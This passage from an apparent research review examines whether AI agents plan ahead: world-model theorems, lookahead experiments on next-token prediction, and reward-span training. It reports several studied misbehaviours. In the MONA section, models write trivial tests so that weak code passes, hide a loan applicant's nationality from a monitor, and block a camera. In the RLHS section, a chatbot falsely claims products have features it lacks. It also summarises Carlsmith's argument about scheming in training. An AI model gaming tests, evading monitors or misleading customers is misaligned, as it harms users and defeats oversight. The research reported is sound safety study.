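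An agent's failure reveals little about which part of the rule went wrong. Success over a wide enough range of situations is more informative, because some kinds of success require knowledge of how the environment works.

In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) consider an agent that keeps making good decisions when its environment changes. They assume the agent knows what has changed but cannot retrain. Their example is a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have already had a treatment. To keep judging the patients' risks accurately, the doctor has to know how the treatment affects their diseases and how those diseases cause symptoms.

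"Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models" proves that if an agent makes near-optimal decisions across a large enough set of changes to its environment, an observer can recover an approximate causal model of the environment from those decisions. The observer does this by mixing different changes and finding the points at which the agent's best decision switches. If the agent always makes the best decision, the recovered model is exact in almost all environments. If the agent makes small errors, the errors in the model grow in proportion to them.

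The proof covers only decisions that don't affect the environment, such as forecasts or diagnoses, so it excludes the shop, where holding a sale empties the shelves. Richens and Everitt expect the result can be extended, and *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) cites a later paper that appears from its title to do this.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, do cover actions that change the environment. They consider an agent that receives different goals, some of which require it to complete several sub-goals in order. The number of sub-goals is the goal's depth, n. The agent need not be perfect, but for every goal up to that depth, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. For n above 1, they prove that an observer can use the agent's choices to estimate the probability P that an action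 leads to a particular result, with an error of at most

√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

Suppose the shop agent's success rate is always at least 90% of the best possible rate, and the true probability that restocking leads to a good month is 0.9. The probability implied by the agent's choices is then off by at most 0.14 if the agent can handle goals with 11 sub-goals, and by at most 0.045 if it can handle 101. An agent that acted as if the probability were 0.4 could not meet this standard.

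The observer finds the probability by giving the agent either-or goals, such as getting at least nine good months out of ten restockings or getting at most eight. If the agent knows each restocking has a 0.9 chance of success, it should aim for at least nine, which has a probability of about 0.74. If it believes the chance is 0.4, it should aim for at most eight. The observer narrows down the probability the agent acts on by changing the numbers and seeing when the agent switches.

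The theorem assumes that the environment has a finite number of states, that the agent can get from any state to any other, and that the probabilities don't change over time. The agent must also observe the whole state, which a shopkeeper can't do because some customers leave without saying what they wanted. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that observe only part of the state, and shows that a narrower set of goals is enough.

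In a small experiment with 20 states and five actions, Richens and colleagues recovered fairly accurate models even from agents that failed completely at some goals, so the method can work when an agent does not meet the theorem's strict standard. The average error fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals. But an agent that succeeds at only one goal provides much less information. GPT-6.1 Sol, for instance, made its profit in *AutoVend* by pursuing one goal in one simulated business, so the theorem does not show that it must have a general model of retail.

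For agents with one-step goals, the result is the opposite. If an agent only has to reach a desired state immediately after its first action, even perfect performance places no useful limit on any of the probabilities. The agent may only need to know which action is more likely to work, not how likely each one is. The paper concludes that such an agent doesn't need a world model. The agent may still have one, so a shop agent's short-sighted choices are not evidence that it lacks causal knowledge. An agent might also have a good world model but fail at long goals because it plans badly.

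The recovered world model predicts what an action will lead to, but may not show which of two simultaneous events causes the other. The theorem shows that the agent's policy contains this information, but not that the agent uses it to plan.

Like the economists, Richens and colleagues recover one unknown by fixing others. Magnac and Thesmar assume that people have correct beliefs and try to recover their payoffs and patience. Richens and colleagues assume that the agent competently pursues the goals it receives, and recover the probabilities. They also describe a version for agents with false beliefs, in which they assume that the agent acts almost optimally according to its own world model and recover that model. For a shop agent that looks two months ahead and fully shares the owner's aim, this version could show that the agent believes p is 0.4. If the agent instead gives next month half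 weight, a researcher using this version could mistake its impatience for pessimism.

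## Training experiments on next-token prediction and looking ahead

Researchers who can train a model can do more than observe its choices. They can change the training objective, keep everything else the same, and see whether the model looks further ahead. Most of the experiments below do this with next-token prediction and measure lookahead in tokens or in steps of a small puzzle.

### How later errors shape earlier computations

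Next-token prediction scores a model on one token at a time, so it seems to give the model no incentive to prepare for anything beyond the next token. If that were right, every language model would start out short-sighted because of its training objective.

But training also adjusts earlier computations to reduce errors on later tokens, because attention lets later positions read the activations from earlier ones. Suppose a model is reading a maths problem about someone who needs 60 snowballs and makes 20 an hour. The word after "hour" may be easy to guess, so the model could also use that position to work out that 60 ÷ 20 = 3. It could then retrieve that result many tokens later, when it writes the answer.

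Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, set out how training can reward this. Let Lⱼ be the error in the prediction made at position j of a text with n positions. Training lowers the total error by following its gradient, which is the rate at which the total changes as each parameter changes. The computation at position i affects the prediction at i and at every later position that reads its activations, so it contributes

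∂Lᵢ/∂θᵢ + ∂Lᵢ₊₁/∂θᵢ + … + ∂Lₙ/∂θᵢ

to the gradient, where θᵢ stands for the parameters as the model uses them at position i. Only ∂Lᵢ/∂θᵢ concerns the next token. Everything after it rewards position i for computing whatever will help later. A transformer uses the same parameters at every position, so training adds up the contributions from all of them.

### Preparing for later tokens and giving up accuracy for them

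A model can anticipate later text without losing accuracy on the next token. In 2022, Murphy and Megan tested several of OpenAI's models for short-sightedness and described the work on the Alignment Forum. They call a model myopic if it produces each token only to minimise the error on that token. A non-myopic model can make a larger error on the current token to reduce the total error.

One commenter on their post pointed to the choice between "a" and "an", which depends on the next word. When he described an orange predator from India to GPT-3, the model was more likely to output "a", which fits "tiger", than "an". Murphy replied that this is still myopic in the sense that matters for safety, because guessing the animal helps the model predict the article.

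Storing information for later can make the current prediction less accurate, but only if the model has limited computation at each position. A model with enough computation can predict the word after "hour" and also divide 60 by 20 for later use. A smaller model may have to do one of these less well, and training pushes it towards the balance with the lowest total error.

Next-token training doesn't reward a model for choosing a token to make later tokens easier to predict. Murphy and Megan imagine a training set in which the word "this" appears 10,000 times. Once, it is followed by a strange string of symbols and then a long run of the letter "a". A model that wrote the strange string could easily predict the next few dozen tokens. But its predictions can't change the training text, so it does best by giving the strange string a probability of 1 in 10,000.

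Training that scores whole responses could reward such a choice, so Murphy and Megan looked for it in models that OpenAI had fine-tuned. They asked each model to pick at random between two lettered options, one offensive and one polite. Across 1,088 prompts, three of the four fine-tuned models favoured the letter of the polite option, while the original GPT-3 models showed almost no preference. The letters are neutral, so the fine-tuned models seemed to be anticipating the words to follow. But Murphy and Megan later realised that a model might instead associate a letter with the offensive text beside it in the prompt.

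Murphy and Megan proposed a better test, in which some prompts would accept an option's letter as a complete answer and others would lead the model to repeat the whole option. If a model avoids the offensive option more strongly when it would have to repeat it, they would count that as non-myopic. Another commenter objected that a model told it is completing a dialogue with an inoffensive assistant would avoid the offensive option just by predicting text well. Murphy and Megan would leave such descriptions out of the prompt, but fine-tuning could create the same expectation without one. Most of the models they tested had learned by imitating human-written and highly rated answers, not by reinforcement learning. Even a positive result could therefore come from ordinary next-token prediction.

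### Training without the later errors

Wu and colleagues consider two reasons why earlier activations might help with later predictions. In pre-caching, the model computes something that doesn't help at the current position but will help later, such as 60 ÷ 20 in the snowball problem. Under the breadcrumbs hypothesis, the information that helps most with the next token also helps later, so the model doesn't need to prepare separately for later tokens.

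To compare pre-caching with breadcrumbs, Wu and colleagues trained models with only the ∂Lᵢ/∂θᵢ part of the gradient. Later positions could still read earlier activations, but training no longer adjusted the computations that produced those activations to reduce errors at later positions. This "myopic training" removes the reward for pre-caching and leaves the breadcrumbs. The myopia gap, their term for how much a myopic model's error exceeds an ordinary model's, therefore measures how much pre-caching helps.

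The first experiment used an artificial task that strongly favours preparation. At each position the model receives a random number x and a 0 or a 1. If it gets a 0, it only has to repeat x, and if it gets a 1, it has to give the sum of sin(10x) over the previous ten numbers. Calculating sin(10x) for the current number never helps with the current output, but a model that leaves all ten calculations until it needs the sum has too much to do at once.

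Ordinary two-layer models had errors between 0.003 and 0.096, depending on how often a 1 appeared. The myopic models had errors between 0.97 and 1.26, compared with 1.26 for always answering zero. The ordinary model learned to compute the sine values in advance even when only 1% of positions required the sum, so that about 90% of those values would never be needed. A linear probe could read sin(10x) from the activations at the position where x appeared. The probe could not have computed this value from x itself, because x has almost no linear relationship with sin(10x).

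Multiplication gave a similar result. The researchers added zeros to numbers of up to five digits, which gave the models more positions to compute at but no new information. The ordinary model did better with the extra zeros and multiplied 99% of pairs of five-digit numbers correctly. The myopic model's accuracy on those pairs fell from 39% to 5%.

With ordinary text the gap was much smaller. Wu and colleagues trained models with GPT-2's 124-million-parameter design on 4.6 million passages cut to 64 tokens. The error was 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training. A model that couldn't read earlier positions at all had an error of 5.33, so the myopic model kept about 94% of the benefit of reading them. The myopic model had a lower error than the ordinary model at the start of a text, where little preparation could have been done at earlier positions, and a higher one later.

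They also measured how much preparing for later tokens worsens the ordinary model's next-token predictions. They trained another model that read the ordinary model's earlier activations but could devote all its own computation to the next token. Its error was 3.26, only about 0.02 lower than the ordinary model's.

Pre-caching mattered more in larger models. In the Pythia series, which runs from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the myopia gap grew with size from the 70-million-parameter model upwards. But the researchers started with Pythia models that had already had ordinary training, then continued training them with one method or the other. Part of the gap may come from having to undo some of that earlier training. The passages were also only 64 tokens long, which limited how far ahead the models could prepare.

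### The path-star task

The sine task shows that next-token training can produce preparation. Bachmann and Nagarajan designed a task on which it often doesn't, in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (2024). A path-star graph has a centre with several arms of equal length. The model gets a list of the connections in random order, the centre and a goal at the end of one arm, and has to write the path between them. Here is a small example:

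```
               7 --- 3 --- 9
              /
   start:    5
              \
               2 --- 8 --- 4    :goal
```

The answer is 5, 2, 8, 4. Nothing near the centre shows whether to go to 7 or 2, so the model has to trace the path back from 4 to 8 to 2 before it writes its first step.

During training, however, the model predicts each node after reading the correct earlier ones. Once it has read the 2, it can find the connection from 2 to 8 in the list, and then the one from 8 to 4. It can therefore predict every node except the one after the centre without using the goal. When it later writes its own path, it picks an arm at random and follows it to the end, so with two arms it is right half the time. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this shortcut the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to cues from people nearby.

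Removing the correct earlier nodes removes the shortcut. *The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) reports that Bachmann and Nagarajan replaced these nodes with meaningless tokens, and that training of this kind can improve performance. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues report that solving the task in reverse also helped. Starting from the 4, the model can look up each step back to the centre, so no step needs lookahead. Reversing the path changes only the order of the text and keeps the next-token objective. The failure on the original task therefore comes from the objective combined with the order of the answer and the correct nodes that training supplies.

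### Changing what the model has to predict

A developer can also train a model with multi-token prediction, where it has to predict several of the following tokens from the same position. At the centre of the example graph, it would have to predict the 2, the 8 and the 4 before reading any of them.

Ustaomeroglu and colleagues compared multi-token training with ordinary training on a different path-finding task, using models with the same design as the smallest GPT-3. On paths of four nodes, the models found a correct path 92% of the time after ordinary training and 88% after multi-token training. On paths of six nodes, the figures were 60% and 85%. Each graph had two correct paths and one decoy, so guessing succeeds more often than on a path-star graph with many arms, and accuracies on the two tasks aren't directly comparable.

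They also measured mutual information, or how much the activations computed before the answer had in common with those behind each later step. It fell to about a fifth of its starting value within ten tokens for sentences from an artificial grammar, but stayed high in path-finding. On the short paths, the early activations contained more information about the second node to be found than about the first, as if the model were working backwards from the goal. Both training methods produced this pattern, so how far ahead the models prepared depended more on the task than on the training objective.

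*Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (Teoh, Tomar and colleagues, 2025) added a different training target. The model's final activations at each position are used to predict the next token and, given that token, the final activations at the next position. A small extra network makes the second prediction during training, and the finished model does not need it. Teoh and colleagues prove that if both kinds of prediction are exact, the activations must contain everything in the earlier text that helps predict the rest. Next-token prediction alone doesn't guarantee this, because a transformer can always look up an earlier token.

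Each method was trained on 200,000 path-star graphs. Next-latent prediction solved close to 100% of new graphs in three layouts, the largest with seven arms and seven nodes on each path. No other method, including ordinary and multi-token training, did so in all three.

The difference is more gradual on a number puzzle called Countdown. Given 90, 8, 20 and 50, the model might have to reach 24, which it can do with 90 × 8 = 720, 50 − 20 = 30 and 720 ÷ 30 = 24. The multiplication looks like a mistake unless the division is already planned. Models given ordinary training solved 33.1% of puzzles. Those given multi-token training solved 39.2% when trained to predict one step ahead and 57.3% when trained to predict eight. With next-latent prediction, the figures were 54.8% and 58.7%. Most calculation errors came in the last equation, where a model that could no longer reach the target wrote a false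 equation that appeared to reach it.

These comparisons are good evidence that the objective affects performance, because the models had the same data, but weaker evidence that it does so by improving planning. Teoh and colleagues also trained models on random routes through Manhattan, and every model learned to predict legal turns. But when the researchers forced random detours on the models, 85% of the ordinary model's routes stayed valid, compared with 95% for both next-latent prediction and multi-token training. The new objectives may have given the models a better map of the streets, which would help even if they looked no further ahead than the ordinary model.

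### How many steps a model can discover

Xu and colleagues tested how far models can look ahead without writing out intermediate steps. They used star graphs like the example above but asked only for the first node after the centre, so the models had no later nodes to predict using the shortcut. A graph's depth is the number of steps in each arm, which is three in the example. They trained each model on graphs of a single depth so that it couldn't learn short paths first and work up to longer ones.

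| Model | Training on the task | Greatest depth solved above chance |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer with 1.6 million parameters | From scratch | 3 |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | Fine-tuning | 3 |
| Qwen 3-32B | Fine-tuning | 5 |
| GPT-4o | Fine-tuning | 5 |
| GPT-5.4, written reasoning switched off | Examples in the prompt only | 7 |

A model passed at a given depth if it clearly beat guessing for at least one number of arms. OpenAI doesn't offer fine-tuning for GPT-5.4, so seven may be an underestimate. Larger models handled graphs with many arms much better than the small transformer did, but they gained only a few steps of depth.

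Xu and colleagues say the results from their small transformer contradict the complete failure that Bachmann and Nagarajan reported. The two findings conflict less than this suggests, because Xu and colleagues tested shorter paths and had removed the shortcut. Even without the shortcut, models failed abruptly when they had to look a step or two further ahead, so the shortcut isn't the only obstacle.

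The way the models learned suggests why. They first learned to name any neighbour of the centre, which is right only by chance. They then either discovered the whole method or started memorising the training graphs. Training doesn't reward a model for tracing the path most of the way back if it still names the wrong node, so it does little to help the model learn the method one step at a time.

Models that found the method could often use it on longer graphs than those they were trained on. Some models trained on graphs of up to five steps did better than chance on graphs of up to eight, although models trained directly on six, seven or eight steps never did. Models taught to write out the path backwards before answering solved graphs of 20 steps, the longest tested, after only 20 training updates.

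The choice of training examples also makes a large difference. Xu and colleagues cite *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2025), in which Saparov and colleagues trained small transformers on a mixture of shallow and deep problems. Those models could look at least 15 steps ahead almost perfectly, without writing out their reasoning. So the same objective could produce a model that looks 3 steps ahead or one that looks 15 steps ahead, depending on whether the training data include easier versions of the problem.

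### Why planning might not show when a model writes

There is also a theoretical argument that next-token prediction already involves whole sequences. Blondel and colleagues (2025) prove that it is equivalent to a kind of model that gives each complete sequence a single score, according to Yan, Zhu and Sanborn (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning*. Yan and colleagues express the connection with a formula that amounts to

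P(x | prompt) = Σ P(x | s) × P(s | prompt)

where x is the next token and the sum covers every possible complete response s. Suppose a description of a zoo ends "The animal in the cage is", and 60% of texts continue with "a tiger", 30% with "an orangutan" and 10% with "an elephant". The correct probability for "an" is 0.4, the total for the two responses that begin with it. After "an", the correct probability for "orangutan" is 0.75, and 0.4 × 0.75 gives back the 30% for the whole phrase. A model that gets every next-token probability right has therefore also got the probability of every complete response right.

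The formula describes what a perfect predictor would achieve, but not whether training will find it. On the path-star graph, the correct probability of going from 5 to 2 is 1, but a model that relies on the shortcut still guesses. The formula also concerns how likely a text is, not how good its consequences are, so a perfect predictor of notes written by short-sighted shopkeepers would write short-sighted notes.

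Yan and colleagues ask why models trained on next-token prediction seem to plan only a short distance ahead when they write. They suggest that a prompt written by a person differs from the text the model would produce, which leaves the model uncertain about what response fits. It starts with a plan based mostly on its general expectations. As more of its own text accumulates, it becomes more certain and the plan changes, so activations from early in the response poorly predict what it writes later.

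To test this, Yan and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct list 60 guesses at people's heights, in 69 runs with different starting numbers. They used each model's activations to predict its later guesses, and the predictions quickly got worse the further ahead they looked. But at a fixed distance of eight tokens, the predictions improved as the list grew, until they explained nearly 80% of the variation for Llama and almost all of it for Qwen. Yan and colleagues interpret this as a plan becoming stable. However, the models always wrote their most probable next token, which can lead a model to repeat a pattern. A repeating list is easy to predict whether or not the model plans.

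A second experiment gave the models 64 numbers drawn from a bell curve and asked them to continue. The first new numbers were often too low. With a true average of 10, for example, Llama's first new number averaged −1.9. When Llama continued from 64 numbers it had written itself, its first new number averaged 9.4. The theory is plausible and this result fits it, but the evidence is thin because Llama clearly improved for only three of the seven averages tested, and none of Qwen's seven differences was statistically significant.

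### From small puzzles to deployed agents

Next-token prediction can produce a model that looks ahead, as the sine task shows. It can still cause short-sightedness when a shortcut or an all-or-nothing puzzle gives the model too little reward for learning to look ahead. In those cases, changing the objective can help, but so can reordering the text or including easier examples.

It is hard to say how often deployed models face such cases. Their training text contains problems of many depths, so it is closer to the mixture that Saparov and colleagues used than to graphs of a single depth. Many deployed models also write out their reasoning, and written reasoning raised the limit on star graphs to at least 20 steps. GPT-5.4 is the only model in these experiments that is close to the current frontier, and nobody outside OpenAI can compare versions of it trained with different objectives.

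Gains on puzzles may also shrink on ordinary text. Teoh and colleagues trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of educational web pages. Next-latent prediction raised the average score on eight standard tests from 58.8 to 59.2 at best, and it made next-token predictions slightly worse. But the tests are mostly short multiple-choice questions, so they might not detect an improvement that would matter to an agent working for months.

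The puzzles also leave out much of what makes running a shop difficult. A path-star graph lists every connection, so a model can find where a path leads by tracing it correctly, and only one path earns any reward. The shop agent has to predict how customers will respond and decide how much next month's profit matters.

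## Training experiments on rewards that count later consequences

Reinforcement learning, unlike next-token prediction, can reward a model for what happens after it answers. But it usually scores one response at a time, so later events affect the reward only if the rater foresees them. Some researchers have lengthened the span that the reward covers, and others have shortened it, to see how the model's behaviour changes.

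### Reward span and learned goal

Joe Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* examines whether AI systems might fake good behaviour during training to gain power. It distinguishes two meanings of "episode". An intuitive episode is a natural-looking unit that ends with a reward, such as a game of chess or a chat with a user. The incentivised episode is the span over which training penalises a model for ignoring consequences. If training runs from 1 January to 1 July, the incentivised episode can't exceed six months, because no update to the model could have depended on anything later.

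These two spans can differ, as they do if someone treats predicting one token as a complete episode.

The goal a model learns can extend further into the future than either. Suppose training rewards an agent for the gold coins it collects in ten minutes. An agent that wants coins within ten minutes and an agent that wants coins for all time might earn the same reward, in which case the reward would not favour the shorter goal. Carlsmith suggests that training might favour the longer goal because it is simpler. A simpler goal might also earn more reward by leaving the agent more capacity for collecting coins. Training may also fail to remove a goal that earns slightly less reward. He compares this to evolution, which has run for only a few billion years but has produced some people who care about what happens in a trillion years.

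Developers may also deliberately use short episodes to teach long-term concerns. Carlsmith gives the example of training a model to be harmless. The training may cover only single conversations, but the developer wants the model to refuse to help with a bomb even if it won't go off for a decade.

These arguments are about what could happen, so they don't establish how often it does. But if they are right, an agent trained to run a shop in episodes that all ended at closing time might still pursue goals that extend well beyond that day.

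Carlsmith's incentivised episode covers only consequences that actually happen and then influence a training update, so a rater's forecast of December sales doesn't lengthen it, however accurate. Experiments on language models mostly rely on forecasts or simulations, because waiting for real consequences would be slow and could harm people.

### Scoring a response by the conversation that follows

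*CollabLLM* applies its simulated later turns to Llama-3.1-8B, with GPT-4o-mini playing the user. The reward is the average, over several continuations, of

task success − min(λ × tokens, 1) + interactivity

Here "tokens" is the amount of text the user has to read and write, and λ sets the penalty for it. Another language model rates interactivity from 0 to 1. The main version looked up to two turns ahead and averaged over three continuations.

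In one example, a user wants a function that splits a text file into words. One response gives a complete program based on guesses about the details, and the other asks the user about them. A language model that rated only the immediate response scored the program higher. A check for working code gave both responses zero, because the program was wrong and the question contained no code. The question scored much higher when the reward included two later turns, since the user's answers led to a correct program.

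The table compares the original model, the same model prompted to be proactive, and models trained with two algorithms, PPO and DPO. BLEU measures how closely a document matches the one the simulated user had in mind.

| Model | Documents (BLEU) | Code that passed | Maths accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 32.2 | 9.3% | 11.0% |
| Original with proactive prompt | 35.0 | 11.0% | 12.5% |
| Trained on later turns, PPO | 38.5 | 14.0% | 13.0% |
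| Trained on later turns, online DPO | 36.8 | 13.0% | 16.5% |

The proactive prompt instructed the model to ask clarifying questions and to anticipate how its response would affect the next few turns. On each task, prompting the original model this way produced between a quarter and a half of the best trained model's gain, so the original model could already do some of this when asked.

The table doesn't show whether the number of later turns counted in the reward mattered, because any training on these tasks might have helped. A better comparison, on document editing, used the same kinds of score but varied the number of simulated turns from zero to three. Rewards that included simulated turns produced better documents, shorter conversations and more interaction than the reward with none, and simulating more turns generally helped more.

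Even this comparison changes more than the reward span, because the simulation also supplies causal information. The simulated user has a particular document or solution as its goal, so the simulated continuations show what a question would bring out. *CollabLLM* describes the reward as an estimate of a response's causal effect. Training would correct the problem whether the original model gave later turns too little weight or gave them enough weight but failed to predict that questions would help.

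The trained model also did not become very selective about asking questions. The researchers took a version trained on coding and had it answer questions about a passage. It asked for clarification on 53% of ambiguous questions, compared with 16% for the original model, but also on about 28% of clear ones, up from about 10%. It may have learned a general habit of asking, or it may be bad at recognising ambiguity.

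In a study with 201 people writing documents, *CollabLLM* raised user satisfaction by 17.6% and reduced the time users spent by 10.4% compared with the original model. Users' ratings rose over conversations of at least eight turns, although the training reward counted only the next two turns. A good early question can help for the rest of the conversation whatever goal the model has learned, so the rising ratings don't show that its goal extended to eight turns.

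### Rating advice after the purchase

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) changed when the rating happens. Its chatbot advises customers in a simulated shop. It has access to the prices and features of three products, but the customer has to ask about the features. A customer might need 8K resolution and want the cheapest television that has it.

With immediate feedback, a language model playing the customer judges the service straight after the conversation. With hindsight feedback, the customer decides whether to buy, learns whether the purchase meets the requirement, and then judges the service. The researchers also calculate the customer's true utility, which is 0 if the customer buys nothing, −1 if the product is unsuitable, and otherwise the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid.

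Llama-2-7B, trained with PPO on immediate feedback, scored 0.97 for satisfaction on a scale from −1 to 1, but its true utility was −0.71. It sometimes claimed that a television had 8K resolution when it didn't. With hindsight feedback, satisfaction was 0.41 and true utility was 0.18. This comparison is stronger evidence about training than the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew, because only the kind of feedback differed between the two training runs.

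Liang and colleagues then had 200 people test two chatbots based on Llama-3-8B, one trained with immediate feedback and the other with hindsight feedback. Before people learned how their purchases had turned out, they rated the chatbots almost equally on a scale from 1 to 5, at 3.74 for immediate feedback and 3.69 for hindsight. Afterwards, the rating for immediate feedback fell to 2.65, while the rating for hindsight was 3.71. The regret rate, based on whether buyers would return the product, was 64% for immediate feedback and 23% for hindsight.

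The chatbot had the product facts under both kinds of feedback, so ignorance about televisions doesn't explain its false claims. But hindsight feedback may still have taught it how customers act on a claim and how they feel later. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B simulated the outcomes for the main results, but true utility was still 0.12 when the chatbot's own model simulated them. The improvement therefore didn't depend much on causal knowledge from a larger model, although training might have helped the chatbot use knowledge it already had.

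A more serious problem for interpreting the result is that the television's resolution was already a fact during the conversation, so a rater with the product sheet could have penalised the false 8K claim without waiting for the purchase. The experiment is good evidence that better-informed feedback makes a chatbot more honest, but weaker evidence that counting later consequences does. By contrast, a rater can't look up how the shop agent's clearance sale will affect December's stock, because those effects haven't happened yet.

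Feedback given in hindsight also helps only with problems that later events reveal. In one failure, two dishwashers, priced at $950 and $770, met the customer's requirement. The chatbot trained with hindsight mentioned only the $950 one, and the customer bought it. The customer learned nothing about the other products afterwards, so they had no reason to penalise the omission in their feedback.

Liang and colleagues also prove how the value of hindsight grows with its length. Suppose a rater sees N steps of consequences after the conversation, rewards range from r₁ to r₂, and γ is the discount factor. The estimated difference in value between two ways of behaving is then wrong by at most

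γᴺ⁺¹(r₂ − r₁) / (1 − γ)

With γ at 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, the error from stopping early is at most 9 when N is 0 and at most about 0.38 when N is 30. These limits don't include error from inaccurate simulated outcomes, so a rater who sees such outcomes could be further off.

### Calculating the right action and taking another

A model may also fail to act on its own correct calculation. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) found this with Google's Gemma 2 models in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*. The models played a game with ten buttons for 50 steps. Each button gives a random reward around a fixed average, which the model can discover only by pressing it. Trying a new button may earn less reward now but reveal a better choice for the remaining steps, so a model that settles too soon on the best button so far is short-sighted over task steps.

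The 9-billion- and 27-billion-parameter models tried about 65% of the buttons on average when they wrote out their reasoning. Without written reasoning, all the models tried only about 25% and mostly stopped trying new ones after ten steps.

The researchers then asked the largest model to follow a standard method called upper confidence bound. This scores each button by its average payout plus a bonus that is larger for buttons the player has pressed less often, and an untried button always comes first. The model's written calculations identified the right button 87% of the time. Even when they did, it pressed the best-scoring button among those it had already tried in 58% of cases, and the right one in only 21%. (The paper's introduction gives 64% for the first figure.)

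This is good evidence that a model doesn't always act on a correct calculation. It is weaker evidence that the model foresaw the benefits of exploring, because the researchers told it which method to use, and it could have followed that method without knowing what each step was for.

Schmied and colleagues next trained the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter models with reinforcement learning that credited each action with the rewards in the rest of the 50-step game. Both models made better choices, and the smaller one increased the share of buttons it tried by 12 percentage points after 30,000 updates. They conclude that training narrowed the gap between knowing and doing. But they measured that gap in the 27-billion-parameter model and report these gains for the smaller ones, so the evidence is indirect.

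The trained models still explored too little. A short reward span can't explain this, since the reward covered the whole game. When the researchers added one point for pressing an untried button, the share of buttons tried rose from 50% to 70%. This bonus was immediate, so a model could learn to explore without considering later steps. The researchers also made the models try every button at the start, and the largest model then did almost as well as the standard method. It could choose well among the buttons once it had enough information, but did not reliably collect that information by itself.

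### Shortening the span on purpose

Rewards that count later consequences can also teach a model to cheat. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) studies reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way its designers don't want. Some hacks need several steps, with an early action making a later reward easier to earn. Ordinary reinforcement learning can teach these hacks because it credits the early action for the later reward.

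Their method, myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval (MONA), removes that credit by setting the discount factor to 0. Each action is trained only on its own reward:

r = rᴵ + rᴬ

Here rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The overseer makes this estimate without seeing what the action leads to.

In one environment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model writes tests for a programming problem and then writes code that has to pass them. The test-writing step earns a reward for correct tests, even if they cover very little. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught the model to write tests that all had the same correct output, so that trivial code would pass. With MONA, the model earned a lower reward during training, but its code did better on high-quality held-out tests.

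Farquhar and colleagues report similar results in two other environments. In a loan-application task, ordinary training taught a model to hide an applicant's nationality in its notes so it could use the information without a monitor detecting it. In a small grid world, an agent learned to block a camera so it could score twice. MONA prevented both hacks.

The programming experiment is a fairly direct test of reward span, although the span is only two task steps. According to the researchers, MONA received no extra information, so the causal-information problem in *CollabLLM* doesn't arise in the same way. The model learned to exploit the connection between its tests and the code's later score only when training gave the test-writing step credit for that score. However, training may have reinforced a habit of writing weak tests without the model planning the exploit each time.

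MONA also shows that a short reward span need not produce short-sighted behaviour. If the owner scores restocking highly today because it should pay off in December, a shop agent can learn to restock even though its training never includes December's profit. Carlsmith similarly argues that an AI that cares only about the reward for its next suggestion could help someone make a billion dollars by the end of next year, provided that person can recognise good suggestions. He acknowledges that some tasks may be too hard for people to judge, and that developers may be unable to control which goals an AI learns.

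So if the shop agent holds the clearance sale instead, the training objective explains this only if the reward span was short and the people scoring the agent's actions also failed to foresee the empty shelves or gave them too little weight.

Because MONA depends on the overseer, an agent has no incentive to learn a good long-term strategy that the overseer doesn't understand, and it can still learn to mislead the overseer within a single step. Farquhar and colleagues found that approval can work even when it is noisy. But if approval depends on observed outcomes, multi-step hacks can return despite the discount factor of 0. The researchers don't recommend MONA for today's systems, because they think the present risks are too limited to justify losing useful strategies.

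### When a discount factor of 0 is not enough

Training can favour later rewards even if its formula ignores them. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020), by Krueger and colleagues, studies systems that change the data they will meet later. For example, a recommendation system that predicts clicks could improve its score by changing what its users like. Krueger and colleagues call an incentive hidden if the system doesn't act on it, and warn that changes to training can reveal it.

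The researchers built small "unit tests" to check for this. In the main one, an agent plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma with its past and future selves. As Carlsmith describes it, the agent can either take 1 point for itself each day or give 10 points to the next day's agent. Each day is an intuitive episode, so an agent that cares only about today should take the point.

According to Carlsmith, agents trained with policy gradients, a common kind of reinforcement learning, take the point. Agents trained with Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of the reward from each action, sometimes learn to give the points away, even though the training ignores future rewards. Of the five Q-learning agents whose results he reprints, three learned to take the point and two gave the points away almost 90% of the time.

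This can happen because the agent's past choices affect today's reward. Suppose nine out of ten generous days follow a generous day, but only half of selfish days do. Generosity then averages 9 points, and selfishness averages 5 + 1 = 6. The agent learns to prefer generosity, even though selfishness would always earn it one more point on the day itself. Training has then given the agent an incentive that extends beyond a single day. Krueger and colleagues also found that population-based training, which selects among several agents, can favour cooperation. A developer who wants an agent to ignore the next day's reward therefore has to check the training method as well as the discount factor.

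The test is harder to use on language models because the researchers designed it for learning algorithms, and a model that has already been trained needs to be given a goal. The goal could go in a prompt, but the result might depend on the wording. Another proposal is to fine-tune the model in the game with a reward that counts only today's points. If it still gives points away, it may be acting on consequences beyond its episode.

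The model might also be imitating cooperative people or agents from its training text. Setting the game in an invented language could make imitation less likely. If the model took the point, the result would still be inconclusive, because a model that has read about the test might recognise it and behave differently elsewhere.

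## Internal measurements of how far ahead models prepare their text

Training can teach a model to prepare for later tokens, but we can't infer from that how much a trained model prepares when it writes. Researchers have tried to measure this by reading and changing models' activations. Several use rhyming couplets, because the first line determines what sound the second must end with before the model starts writing it.

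### The rhyming-couplet test

Suppose a model has to complete a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". It could improvise, writing a sensible line and looking for a rhyme only at the end, or it could pick a rhyme word first and write a line that leads up to it. Both methods can produce the same couplet, so researchers can't tell from the text alone which one the model used, but they can test this by intervening on its activations. A model that improvises has no rhyme choice to change before it starts the line. If the model has already picked "rabbit", changing that choice to "habit" should also change the words leading up to the rhyme.

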